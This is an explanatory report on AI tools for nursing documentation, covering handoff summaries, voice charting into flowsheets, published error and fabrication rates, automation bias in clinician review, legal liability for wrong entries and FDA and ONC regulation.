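Oracle has not published error rates for its nursing summaries, so the evidence comes from other tools. The largest body of data on nursing handoff is from the Taiwanese hospitals, where nurses handled about 327,000 AI drafts between October and December 2024. They edited roughly 73% of them before confirming, with rates from 51% to 86% depending on the hospital, month and shift. (The counts of edited drafts at one hospital are identical in October and November for all three shifts, which looks like a copying error, so the total is approximate.)

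That figure shows that nurses usually thought the draft needed some work, but it is not an error rate. Chen and colleagues did not record what the nurses changed, so adding a relative's phone number counts the same as correcting a wrong result. They also did not compare the drafts with a reference standard, so the unedited 27% may include drafts with errors that nobody noticed.

HCA's tool has a rating closer to a measure of accuracy. Nurses at one HCA facility rated it 86% factual and 90% helpful, according to Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?*. It is unclear what the 86% refers to. An error in one report in seven would be tolerable in a draft that someone checks, but if one statement in seven were wrong, almost every report would contain several errors. The figures also come from Google, which helped build the tool. The development process is more encouraging,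 since nurses reviewed the output three or four times and marked what was unnecessary, repetitive, inaccurate or missing. The tool was in a five-hospital pilot at the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA and Google built a nurse-approved AI tool*, and HCA Healthcare's *Industry-Leading Innovation Produces Industry-Leading Outcomes* (2026) still lists it among the company's innovations.

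Studies of doctors' documents have counted errors more carefully. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, written by physicians, GPT-5.1 and a DeepSeek model. The physicians' records had 1.38 errors on average, against 2.31 for GPT-5.1 and 2.56 for DeepSeek. Most of the difference was in omissions, which averaged 0.68 per record for the physicians, 1.45 for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for DeepSeek. Fabrications were about equally common in all three groups, at roughly one for every four records.

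*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026), a study of 31 AI summaries of phone calls about heart attack patients, also found that omissions were more common than inaccuracies. Raters noted several missing details that the receiving team could have used, including laboratory tests and relevant history, though they often praised the summaries for leaving out unimportant talk. Inaccuracies were uncommon, but some would matter a great deal in a handoff. Several times, a summary stated that the patient had received a drug when a doctor had said only that it was under consideration or ready to give. Two summaries had events in the wrong order. These summaries were based on speech rather than a chart, but a doctor's note can just as easily mention a drug that the patient never received.

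In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), reviewers compared summaries of 100 emergency visits by GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 with the doctors' original notes. The models could write accurate summaries but sometimes fabricated or omitted information. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, though a few could still have been dangerous.

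*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences in AI-drafted clinical notes. They found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those significant enough to affect diagnosis or management. At that rate, a nurse with five patients and a 15-sentence shift summary for each would read about one fabricated sentence per shift, and a significant one about every other shift. The real rate for nursing summaries could easily be several times higher or lower, since it depends on the model, the instructions and the records.

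These results are hard to compare because one study counts errors per sentence, another counts them per record, and a third uses nurses' ratings. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) noted that there was little evidence on validated ways for people to judge AI summaries of real records with many notes. Several of the models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

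In *AI‐powered nursing handoffs*, Vald, Sermet and colleagues (2025) invited 2,118 nurses at the University of Iowa's health system to assess a proposed AI report template. The 108 who replied had doubts about accuracy but thought AI would be useful to them. Since only 5% replied, the respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

### SBAR, I-PASS and the conversation between nurses

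Hospitals tried to make handoffs more reliable long before language models, mainly by giving them a fixed structure. In one such structure, SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), the nurse says what is happening now, how the patient got there, what the nurse thinks is wrong and what should happen next. The Taiwanese hospitals use ISBAR, in which the nurse identifies the patient first.

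I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. Contingency plans are instructions for what might go wrong, such as whom to call if the blood pressure falls below a certain level. In the synthesis, the person taking over repeats the main points and asks questions, so that both people can check for misunderstandings.

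The best-known evidence that structured handoff reduces harm is a 2014 study of I-PASS by Starmer and colleagues in nine children's hospitals. After resident doctors learned the method, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm from medical care fell from 4.7 to 3.3. However, the study compared periods before and after the change without separate control hospitals, and the programme included training and observation as well as the I-PASS format. The participants were doctors, so the effect may not be the same size for nurses. The evidence for SBAR is weaker. Müller and colleagues reviewed eleven studies in 2018 and found moderate evidence that it improves patient safety, especially in phone calls.

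Software can support such a structure without AI. *The electronic health record as a teaching and learning tool*, a review, describes a Stanford project in which Tisdale and colleagues added an I-PASS template to the EHR. Resident doctors' handoffs then included illness severity and vital signs far more often, and nurses reported paging the on-call team less. The project measured how complete the handoffs were, not whether fewer patients came to harm.

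AI could also check a handoff for gaps. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes models trained to detect missing items in SBAR notes. Two of the simpler models caught about 75% of cases of missing safety information. All 5,000 notes in the data were AI-generated, so performance on real notes is unknown. Still, a warning that the allergy field is empty would address omissions, which source links are bad at catching.

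AI can draft the patient summary in an I-PASS handoff and fill in much of the action list from orders. But illness severity and contingency plans require judgement about the patient, and the synthesis requires a second person who can answer.

The chart is also incomplete, particularly at the end of a shift, when the outgoing nurse may still have observations to enter. A day nurse may know things that never reach the chart, such as that the patient has become unusually quiet, that the daughter is upset about the discharge plan, or that a drip works only when the arm is straight. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, a 2026 paper, notes that existing AI handoff tools generally work from a single stream of information, such as the EHR.

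Recording bedside conversations could capture more of what people say, but it also introduces errors. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype in Austrian nursing homes that produced documentation from recordings of staff with residents. After four mock interactions, the researchers recorded 40 real ones. Every summary contained something useful for the record, but the summaries also contained inaccurate or irrelevant material.

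At handoff, the outgoing nurse can correct the summary in conversation. If the night nurse says "I see the potassium is low", the day nurse can reply that it was low this morning and has been normal since two o'clock. For this to work, the night nurse should read the summary first and bring questions, and the two nurses should go through the main points together. If the hospital shortens the conversation because it has the summary, the night nurse has to find the afternoon result alone.

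## Entering observations in the chart by voice

Unlike search and summaries, voice charting changes the chart. If the software transcribes "pulse 88" as "pulse 98" and the nurse does not notice, the wrong number stays in the record. The next nurse and the doctor will read it as a measurement, and any automatic alert will use it.

A spoken value can go wrong in more ways than a sentence in a doctor's note because it has to be recorded in the right field, in the right unit, at the right time and for the right patient. If 250 millilitres of urine is recorded as fluid intake instead of output, the patient's fluid balance is off by 500 millilitres. Entering a weight of 150 pounds as 150 kilograms more than doubles the recorded weight, along with any drug dose that depends on it. A pulse entered in the wrong patient's chart puts a false value there and leaves the reading missing from the right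 patient's chart.

### From speech to flowsheet

Oracle has not published how its agent fills the fields, but researchers at Microsoft have described their own method and tested it on nurses' dictations from three hospitals (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025, *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*).

Suppose a nurse says, "blood pressure 128 over 76, pulse 88, pain four out of ten, 250 millilitres of urine". The software first transcribes the sentence with the same kind of speech recognition as voice search. A language model then splits the text into four segments, one for each clinical fact.

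For each segment, the software searches the hospital's flowsheets and shortlists rows with a similar meaning. Corbeil and colleagues added this step because flowsheets can have thousands of rows, more than most language models could process at once. The model then chooses a row from the shortlist and converts the nurse's words into a value the row permits, either a number or an option from a list. The software can also give the model earlier dictations with their correct entries as examples. In a finished product, the nurse would then see a draft, correct it if necessary and file it.

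| Spoken words | Flowsheet row | Value | What the software has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "blood pressure 128 over 76" | Systolic pressure; diastolic pressure | 128 mmHg; 76 mmHg | One phrase contains two values |
| "pulse 88" | Pulse | 88 beats per minute | The nurse did not say the unit, and there may be separate rows for a pulse taken by hand and one from a monitor |
| "pain four out of ten" | Pain score | 4 | The hospital may use several pain scales, and "ten" is not a value |
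| "250 millilitres of urine" | Urine output | 250 mL | The urine may have come from a catheter, which often has its own row |

The sentence doesn't include the patient's name or the time. As in voice search, the software presumably takes the patient from the open chart. It probably records the time of dictation. If the ward adds up fluids at 14:00, and the nurse measures the urine at 13:50 but dictates at 14:10, the 250 millilitres count towards the wrong period unless the nurse states the time of the measurement.

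The nurse can catch these errors by checking the draft. It should show each value with its row, unit and time, because "88" alone could be a normal pulse or a worryingly low oxygen saturation. Pennic does not mention a draft in Oracle's agent, though there may well be one. Before buying, a hospital should find out whether the agent can enter a value in the chart without the nurse confirming it.

### Corrections, comparisons and silence

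People rarely dictate as neatly as in the example. A nurse might say, "pulse 88, no, sorry, 98". Language models usually handle this sort of correction, and Corbeil and colleagues added hesitations and changes of mind to their artificial test dictations. A

harder case is "pain six, no, that was before the tablet, it's three now". Both scores are correct, and both belong in the chart with their own times. Software that treats every "no" as a correction would delete the six and lose the evidence that the tablet worked.

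"Left hand weaker than this morning" is harder still. If the row offers "strong", "moderate" and "weak", the software has to look up the morning's entry, and if that was "strong", the hand could now be either "moderate" or "weak". Corbeil and colleagues found that their models erred mainly in matching a described situation to a value on a medical scale and in inferring a medical identifier that the nurse had left out. The safest response is to ask the nurse for the grade and keep the comparison as a comment, because new weakness on one side can be a sign of a stroke.

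If the nurse doesn't mention nausea, the software should leave that field empty, because "Nausea: none" would mean that somebody had asked. But nurses also use phrases such as "everything else normal". The software could record that as one "within defined limits" entry for each body system, which many flowsheets allow, or as dozens of detailed normal findings, some of which the nurse never checked. A hospital has to decide which it wants before it switches on the tool.

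Sometimes the nurse's words fit none of the options. A patient may describe a pain as "like a tight belt" when the list contains only aching, burning, sharp and stabbing. The software can pick the nearest option, leave the field blank or put the words in a comment. Picking the nearest option loses information that a doctor might want, since pressure around the chest suggests different causes from a stabbing pain. Leaving the field blank avoids a wrong entry, but the software needs to tell the nurse that it has not filed the description. Otherwise the nurse may believe that it is in the chart.

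### Precision and recall

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such tools by comparing the software's entries with a reference list that expert nurses have drawn up from the same dictation:

precision = correct entries / all entries the software made

recall = correct entries / all entries in the reference list

The blood pressure sentence should give five entries. Suppose the software records both pressures, the pulse and the pain score correctly, misses the urine, and adds "nausea: none" and "breathing: room air", which the nurse never mentioned. Four of its six entries are correct, so its precision is 4/6, or 67%. It made four of the five entries it should have made, so its recall is 4/5, or 80%. A wrong value in the right row, such as a pulse of 98, lowers both measures, because the software has made a false entry and failed to make the true one.

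Many studies combine precision and recall in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and comes to 73% here. The score gives equal weight to both kinds of error, but they have different consequences on a ward. Poor recall mostly takes up the nurse's time, provided that the nurse notices what is missing and types it in, while poor precision puts false statements in the chart. The F1 score also counts recording 2,500 millilitres of urine instead of 250 as no worse than recording "aching" instead of "burning".

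### A voice tool in a Taiwanese hospital

*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, published in JMIR Nursing in June 2026, is the most detailed recent study of a voice charting tool that nurses have used on real wards. Su, Wang and colleagues developed the tool at China Medical University Hospital in Taichung. Nurses dictate into a mobile device during routine care. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, transcribes the recording, and GPT-4o sorts the text into the four parts of a DART note: data (what the nurse observed), action, response and teaching. The nurse then checks the note and uploads it to the hospital's record system.

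Nurses in Taiwan switch between Mandarin and English medical terms within a sentence, which the standard version of Whisper handled badly, so Su and colleagues trained it further. Their speech data included about 24 hours of recordings from 525 nurses, six hours of ward conversations and nine hours of artificial speech to cover drug names and clinical terms. For the evaluation, they used 327 recordings from routine care, each with a manual transcript and a reference note that nurses had verified.

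The extra training reduced the error rate across Chinese characters, English words and numbers from 44.79% to 6.67%. The average recording had about 45 of these, so roughly three errors per recording remained. The article does not report how many of them were in numbers.

Su and colleagues then tested how well GPT-4o sorted the text, using transcripts from standard Whisper, from the trained version and from people:

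| Part of the note | F1, standard Whisper | F1, trained Whisper | F1, human transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Action | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Response | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Teaching | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Good speech recognition clearly helped, but a perfect transcript would have added only three points to the average. Most of the remaining errors came from the sorting. Su and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 0.05 compared with human transcripts, and the average met that standard. They report that all four parts did too, but their figures for "action" differ by 0.06.

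Su and colleagues' scores measure only whether each part of the note had any content when it should. If the nurse dictated a pulse of 88 and the "data" part contained a pulse of 98, the score would not change. The scores therefore don't show how often Oracle's agent would enter spoken values correctly across hundreds of separate rows.

In a separate test for fabrications, GPT-4o broke each note into individual claims and checked them against the manual transcript. On average, 2.51% of the content was unsupported, and 26 of the 327 notes (8%) contained at least one unsupported claim. The figures were almost the same with human transcripts (2.35% and 28 notes), so the language model must have caused most of the fabrications by itself. With standard Whisper, one note in five contained an unsupported claim.

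GPT-4o was thus grading notes it had written itself, and the test could not detect omissions because it checked only what the notes contained. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the study lacked a quantitative review of the notes by nurses. They call for one, particularly for drug doses and invasive device settings, where a small change in a number could do the most harm.

Use of the tool was optional, and the number of notes nurses produced with it each month doubled from 32,724 in March 2025 to 65,417 in August. Of the 982 nurses on the participating units, 120 volunteered feedback, and 91 of those had a favourable experience. The other 29 were dissatisfied and complained mainly about recognition errors and having to check the notes. The volunteers may have been keener on the tool than their colleagues, so the growth in voluntary use is stronger evidence that nurses found it worth using.

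### Filling flowsheet rows

Research on filling individual flowsheet rows from speech is very new. Georgia HIMSS's *Emerging Technologies*, an undated review, found no studies of nurses on general medical and surgical wards using speech to enter discrete data in fixed fields. Microsoft researchers have since organised what they describe as the first competition on the problem. *Overview of the MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026 Shared Task* (Michalopoulos, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 teams took part.

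Corbeil and colleagues used 149 real transcripts of nurses' dictations on their rounds. Expert nurses had found 1,788 observations in them, an average of twelve per dictation. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached an average F1 of 88.5% with instructions alone and 92.4% when it also received examples of similar dictations with the correct entries. The examples came from a separate database for each hospital, so a hospital would probably have to prepare examples for its own flowsheets to get similar results.

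The competition used simulated dictations, which expert nurses then labelled, according to the organisers' page for MEDIQA-SYNUR. The software had to choose from 193 possible observations, far fewer than in a real hospital's flowsheets. Two of the teams reported these results:

| Study | Test material | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* | 199 simulated dictations | 78.6% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
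| Hwang and Kwak (2026), in *Team MKC at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* | the same | 78.6% | 80.7% | 79.6% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 appeared to do worse on an easier task than the older GPT-4.1 did on a harder one. One likely reason is that the simulated dictations were longer, averaging 192 words, while the averages at the three hospitals ranged from 28 to 88. Karim and Uzuner also found that errors rose more strongly with the number of facts in a dictation than with its length. A nurse who dictates one or two topics at a time may therefore get better results than one who covers everything in one long dictation.

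The scoring also understated the software's accuracy. Some reference entries had the code "03" where the software wrote "3", and the scoring program counted each such pair as two errors even when the content was right. If all of these entries were correct, Karim and Uzuner's precision would rise to about 84% and their recall to about 88%. The program also required free text to match exactly, and the software matched none of the 12 pain descriptions in the reference list word for word.

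Of the 608 false entries in Karim and Uzuner's test, 498 were for observations that did not appear in the reference list, and 110 were wrong values for observations that did. Many of the extra entries had some basis in what the nurse said. For example, the software filled in "secondary diagnosis" 61 times, while the expert nurses had used it only three times. Such entries clutter the chart more than they endanger the patient. The wrong values are more worrying, though some of them were also formatting problems, involving temperature units.

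Karim and Uzuner had the model check its own entries in a second pass, which raised the F1 score by less than 0.1 percentage points. This gives little support to the idea that a second AI check could replace the nurse's. Showing the model the permitted rows helped much more, raising recall from 69% to 85% in Hwang and Kwak's development tests.

Hwang and Kwak also noticed that a temperature of 37.5 °C sometimes appeared in the data as "375". Ordinary software can catch this with a rule that rejects impossible temperatures. A similar rule would not catch a pulse of 88 recorded as 98, since both are plausible.

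Nobody should expect a perfect score, because two experts who labelled the same tenth of Microsoft's artificial dictations agreed on 86.8%. Many of their disagreements probably concerned borderline findings, but a spoken blood pressure has only one right answer, so hospitals should ask vendors for separate error rates for numbers. If a nurse entered all of a shift's 631 to 875 observations by voice and 1% of the values were wrong, the nurse would enter six to nine wrong values that shift.

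All of these flowsheet tests started from written text, so speech recognition would add further errors. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review, cites an evaluation that found a word error rate of about 7.4% for automatic transcription, against 0.4% for professional transcribers. The clinically important errors often involved drug names, or the measurements, negations and left/right distinctions that make up nearly all of a flowsheet.

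### Dictation and ambient listening

A nurse who dictates speaks to the software to have her words recorded, whereas ambient listening software records an ordinary conversation at the bedside and drafts documentation from it. Ambient listening suits a doctor's consultation better than a nurse's work, much of which is silent. The nurse reads a number off a monitor, looks at a wound, feels a pulse in the foot and empties a urine bag, and has no reason to mention any of it to the patient.

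With an ambient tool, the nurse therefore has to say these findings aloud, which is close to dictation. The tool also has to separate them from everything else said in the room. A patient may say that her pain was "an eight last night" or that her husband is diabetic, and a visitor may answer for her. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) studied misattribution, in which the software credits speech to the wrong person. Such an error could record a daughter's headache on the flowsheet as the patient's.

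Short answers are another problem. The 2026 review of speech recognition reports that systems failed on more than 94% of "yes/no" cues. If the nurse asks, "Any pain?" and the software misses the patient's "mm-hm", it has no answer to chart. A nurse who dictates would say "patient reports pain", which is much easier to process.

Dictation has its own costs. The nurse has to remember to do it, and it can interrupt a conversation. Some patients seem to like it, though. Georgia HIMSS describes a 2012 Australian survey in which 64% of patients said that hearing the dictation made them more confident that the clinician had recorded their information correctly. A patient who hears "pain four" can also object that it is a six, which is a check that no silent keyboard entry allows. (Ambient tools raise more questions about consent, because they record patients and visitors as well as the nurse.)

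Judging by its publicity, Oracle offers nurses dictation. Pennic writes that nurses "dictate" observations and contrasts this with the ambient tools that write doctors' notes. The nursing agent therefore seems quite different from Oracle's agent for doctors, which started out by listening to consultations. Dictation is also the more cautious choice for discrete data, since the nurse decides what goes into the chart before the software acts.

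The distinction is less clear in the market, where "ambient" has become a selling point. Even the competition's organisers describe their material as both nurse dictations and nurse-patient conversations. A hospital will learn more by asking what the nurse has to say aloud and when the microphone is on than by asking whether a product is ambient.

### Epic, Microsoft, Ambience and Abridge

Epic calls its ambient charting tool "Chart with Art". HIT Consultant (2026) reported on 29 July that Mount Sinai Medical Center in Florida had become the first health system in the state and the fourth in the country to extend the tool from doctors to inpatient nurses. Epic's tool reached some hospital nurses before Oracle's general release in September, but only at a few health systems.

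HIT Consultant presents Chart with Art as a way to reduce keyboard work for nurses, who enter both structured data and written progress notes. It also lists frequent interruptions and multilingual patients as difficulties for ambient tools on wards. Both would be worth testing in a trial, where the nurse could stop halfway through an assessment to help another patient, or speak Spanish with the patient and English to the software. The nearly 30% reduction in charting time per encounter reported in the article comes from Mount Sinai's doctors, not its nurses.

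Microsoft's tool works inside Epic's software. DailyNurse reports that it launched at Tampa General, another Florida health system, in Rover, Epic's mobile app for nurses. It turns nurses' spoken notes into documentation in real time. DailyNurse calls this ambient listening, but "spoken notes" sounds more like dictation. Microsoft announced nursing functions for its clinical assistant, Dragon Copilot, in October 2025, almost a year before Oracle's release. Microsoft researchers published the accuracy scores above, though the commercial tool may differ from the method they tested. Oracle has published nothing comparable for nurses.

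Ambience Healthcare presented its nursing suite in June 2026. According to Fred Pennic (2026), in *Ambience Healthcare Unveils AI-Native Inpatient Nursing Suite to Reduce Cognitive Burden*, the nurse narrates an assessment and the software fills in the flowsheets. It links each value to the phrase it came from, and the nurse confirms the values before filing them. The links make checking faster because the nurse can compare "pain score 4" with "pain four out of ten". They are less useful if the software misheard the nurse, since the transcript would contain the same wrong number as the flowsheet, and the nurse would have to remember the value or measure it again.

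Abridge is best known for drafting doctors' notes from conversations. In 2024 it announced that it would work with Mayo Clinic and Epic to develop an ambient documentation tool for nurses. Development was just starting, so the announcement does not establish when other hospitals could buy a finished product. In Abridge's notes for doctors, readers can trace a passage back to the conversation behind it. A hospital would want the same feature for individual flowsheet values in a nursing version, and would want to know whether the nurse confirms those values one by one or all at once.

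Early installations of voice documentation for nurses covered only a limited number of flowsheet rows, and adoption and efficiency improved as hospitals added more, according to an article by Healthcare NOW Radio. In the article's example, a nurse identifies the patient by room number and then reports a pain score, the location and type of pain, a warm compress, half a lunch eaten and 150 cc of urine. This is more convenient than opening several flowsheets, but it combines most of the difficulties in one dictation, including identifying the patient, because a room number is no longer reliable once somebody has moved a bed. It would be sensible for a hospital with Oracle's agent to start with vital signs and fluids, where the permitted values are simple and the nurse can check each one against the monitor or the measuring jug.

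## Review by the nurse, legal responsibility and patient privacy

Oracle relies on clinicians to catch the agent's mistakes. In its August 2026 release, Oracle wrote, "Clinicians remain responsible for reviewing, editing, and signing all documentation." However, that sentence follows a description of dictation for doctors, and the release came out almost four weeks before nurses got the agent.

The wording for nurses is vaguer. On its product page, Oracle says that users apply "their professional judgment", but does not mention a confirmation step for spoken entries. Oracle probably included one, because the Foundation EHR normally has one for typed entries. A value that a nurse types into a flowsheet appears in a different colour until the nurse signs it. The agent could fill in the cells in the same way and leave the nurse to sign them.

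Signing is also a safeguard for only one of the three functions, flowsheet entry. A nurse reads a search result or a summary and acts on it without signing anything, so the only check is the nurse's own decision to look at the underlying record.

### What a reviewer needs

The argument for review is that an error does no harm if a trained person corrects it before anyone relies on it. This assumes the nurse has time to check, can see what the software's output is based on, and notices when something is missing.

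When a nurse dictates a pulse of 88, the best time to check the entry is right away, while the monitor still shows that number. But a colleague may call the nurse away, and twenty minutes later the nurse has two more patients' numbers in mind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says in its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation during a critical, time-sensitive task.

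A nurse can see the source more easily for a summary than for a spoken value, because the software can link each sentence to the chart. But opening every link for five patients would mean doing the reading that the summary was supposed to save. In practice the nurse will open a few links, probably for the sentences that look odd, and could miss a false statement that seems plausible for the patient.

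Omissions are the hardest errors to notice, especially for a nurse starting a shift. The outgoing nurse knows what happened and would spot many of them at once, so it would make sense for hospitals to have that nurse read the summary before the handoff. The FDA recommends that decision support software point out missing or unexpected input data, which helps when a result never reached the software but not when the language model left out a result that was in the chart.

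### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Researchers have measured it in clinicians many times, though mostly in doctors and with tools unlike Oracle's.

The closest experiment to reviewing an AI draft is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI-written drafts, four of which contained errors planted by the researchers. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors on average and sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor addressed the errors in all four drafts.

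In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was correct, but for only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%, too low for review to be a reliable safeguard.

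Older decision support tools produced a smaller effect. In a 2012 review, Goddard and colleagues pooled a few studies and estimated that wrong decisions were 26% more likely with wrong advice than with no advice.

Nurses also miss errors when they check without AI. In a simulation that Douglass and colleagues published in 2018, only 9% of nurses who checked alone noticed a wrong dose for the patient's weight, compared with 33% when two nurses checked. Just over half of the nurses who checked alone noticed a wrong vial, and all of those who checked in pairs did. A wrong number in a flowsheet is more like the wrong dose than the wrong vial, so a nurse who reviews a flowsheet alone may well miss it.

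None of these experiments measured how many errors nurses would miss with Oracle's agent. The radiologists did not know the right answer, but a nurse who has just read a pulse from the monitor does, so the results probably overstate the problem for values that the nurse checks immediately. The results are more relevant to summaries, where the reader depends on the software for information.

By a rough calculation, if 1% of values were wrong, a nurse who charted everything by voice would have six to nine errors to find per shift. A nurse who caught a third of them, as the doctors did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, would leave four to six in the chart. A nurse who caught 90% would leave fewer than one.

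Better software may also make people worse at checking. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Nurses could easily start missing more mistakes too after a week without finding one, although the experiment didn't involve medical records. If the software improved enough, fewer errors would still reach the chart, but the reduction would be smaller than its accuracy alone would suggest.

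Review can change outcomes when it is somebody's main task. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI, gives figures from a Medicare pilot in which AI screens requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. But those cases were still undecided when the clinicians got them, whereas a nurse gets a field that is already filled in and needs only a click, between other tasks.

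### Designs that make checking easier

The evidence that explanations reduce automation bias is disappointing, although they are a popular remedy. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, the drop was 9.1 points, but the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance.

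Links to sources may work better than those highlights, because a nurse who opens a link can see if the source differs from the claim. Software could also remove the need to open links by showing the source next to the claim, so that "supplement given 08:00" appears beside the entry in the medication record.

For voice charting, the agent could ask the nurse to separately confirm values that would do the most harm if wrong, such as weight. It could also flag a value that differs sharply from the previous one, such as a weight of 150 kilograms for a patient who weighed 68 the day before. If it asked for confirmation of every value, nurses would see the same prompt hundreds of times in a shift and learn to dismiss it.

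A hospital can also measure how well its nurses check the agent's drafts. During training, it could put known errors into practice charts and count how many the nurses find. Once the agent is in use, an observer could write down readings at the bedside and later compare them with the signed entries. Counting edits would not be enough, because an unedited draft may have been correct or may have gone unread.

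### Who answers for a wrong entry

Suppose the agent enters a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms, the nurse signs the entry, and a doctor orders a blood thinner dosed by weight. The patient receives more than twice the right dose and bleeds.

Once a nurse signs an entry, it counts as the nurse's own. In a negligence case, the usual question is whether a reasonably careful nurse in the same circumstances would have noticed the mistake. State boards of nursing, which license nurses, can also discipline them for inaccurate records. In a 2022 position statement, the American Nurses Association said that AI supports a nurse's knowledge and skill but does not replace them, and that nurses remain accountable for their practice even when technology fails.

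The hospital is usually liable too, because an employer is legally responsible for its employees' negligence at work. It may also be at fault itself, for example if it switched off a warning about implausible weights or gave nurses so many patients that they could not check their entries. The doctor and the pharmacist would also have to explain why they accepted the weight.

Oracle could be liable if a defect in the software caused the error, but that is harder to prove. Software companies have long used contracts to shift responsibility to their customers. Koppel and Kreda described in 2009 how health software vendors used "hold harmless" clauses to protect themselves even when their product had contributed to the harm. A hospital's contract with Oracle may set out who pays, but it cannot by itself take away an injured patient's right to sue Oracle, because the patient never signed it.

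In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit over an order screen in hospital software made by Cerner, which Oracle bought. A patient had suffered brain damage after surgery, and the patient's side argued that the screen's design had delayed the oxygen monitoring the doctor meant to order. The court did not find Cerner at fault, but it let the claim proceed even though a clinician had placed the order. A patient harmed by a badly designed voice tool could make a similar argument.

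Oracle says on its product page that its AI features "can be used to assist users". This wording supports the view that the nurse makes the decisions, but it would not settle a lawsuit. Oracle also warns buyers on the page not to rely on the content for purchasing decisions, but that stronger disclaimer covers features marked as future plans, not voice charting.

Holding the nurse responsible for an error is reasonable if the nurse had a real chance to catch it, but much less reasonable if the agent files twelve values at once while the next patient is already calling. The hospital should at least keep a log of what the software proposed, what the nurse changed and when the nurse signed. Without that log, nobody could tell whether the agent transcribed a weight incorrectly or the nurse misspoke.

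### When the FDA would regulate the agent

In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of health software from the legal definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers certified electronic records that are equivalent to a paper chart, as long as the software does not interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. Voice charting seems to fit this exclusion because it stores what the nurse observed. Search that only displays a result should fit too.

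The regulatory status of summaries is less clear because the software selects and condenses information. They may instead qualify under the exclusion for clinical decision support, which has four conditions. The last column of the table applies FDA's guidance to a nursing summary and is not an agency ruling.

| To stay outside device regulation, the software must | A nursing summary |
| --- | --- |
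| Not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns from monitors | Passes if it uses stored results, but not if it analyses a continuous heart tracing |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | Passes. FDA's examples include a potassium level in an EHR |
| Support a health professional's decisions without replacing or directing their judgement | Probably passes. FDA lists patient summaries as an example and counts registered and licensed practical nurses as professionals |
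| Let the professional review the basis of any recommendation independently | Depends on whether it shows its sources, and fails if the recommendation is for an urgent decision |

The condition about urgent decisions matters most on a ward. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, lists recommendations that need a response within 24 hours among the functions that the FDA regulates. Nurses make most of their decisions within that period. The FDA would probably treat software as a device if it produced a time-critical prediction such as "high risk of cardiac arrest tonight, call the doctor", whereas "Potassium 2.9 at 06:10" is information.

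Cooley also points out that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That is a fair criticism of the guidance, but the experiments with doctors and radiologists provide much better evidence for the concern.

According to JD Supra's legal bulletin *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, marketing claims that suggest clinical decision-making or time-critical use can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight. Oracle's product page advertises "AI driven recommendations at the point of care" and promises that users will "understand the basis for recommendations and can act with trust". The promise about understanding the basis closely resembles the fourth condition. However, the FDA wants professionals to rely primarily on their own judgement, which is not quite the same as acting with trust.

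### What federal certification requires

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a separate federal programme that certifies EHRs. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a new rule known as HTI-5, describes the programme as voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

As of early December 2026, developers of certified software must still disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert, and manage the tool's risks. The disclosures, called "model cards", cover who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. ONC finalised the HTI-5 rule in October, and Nonalgorithmic reports that both requirements end on 28 December.

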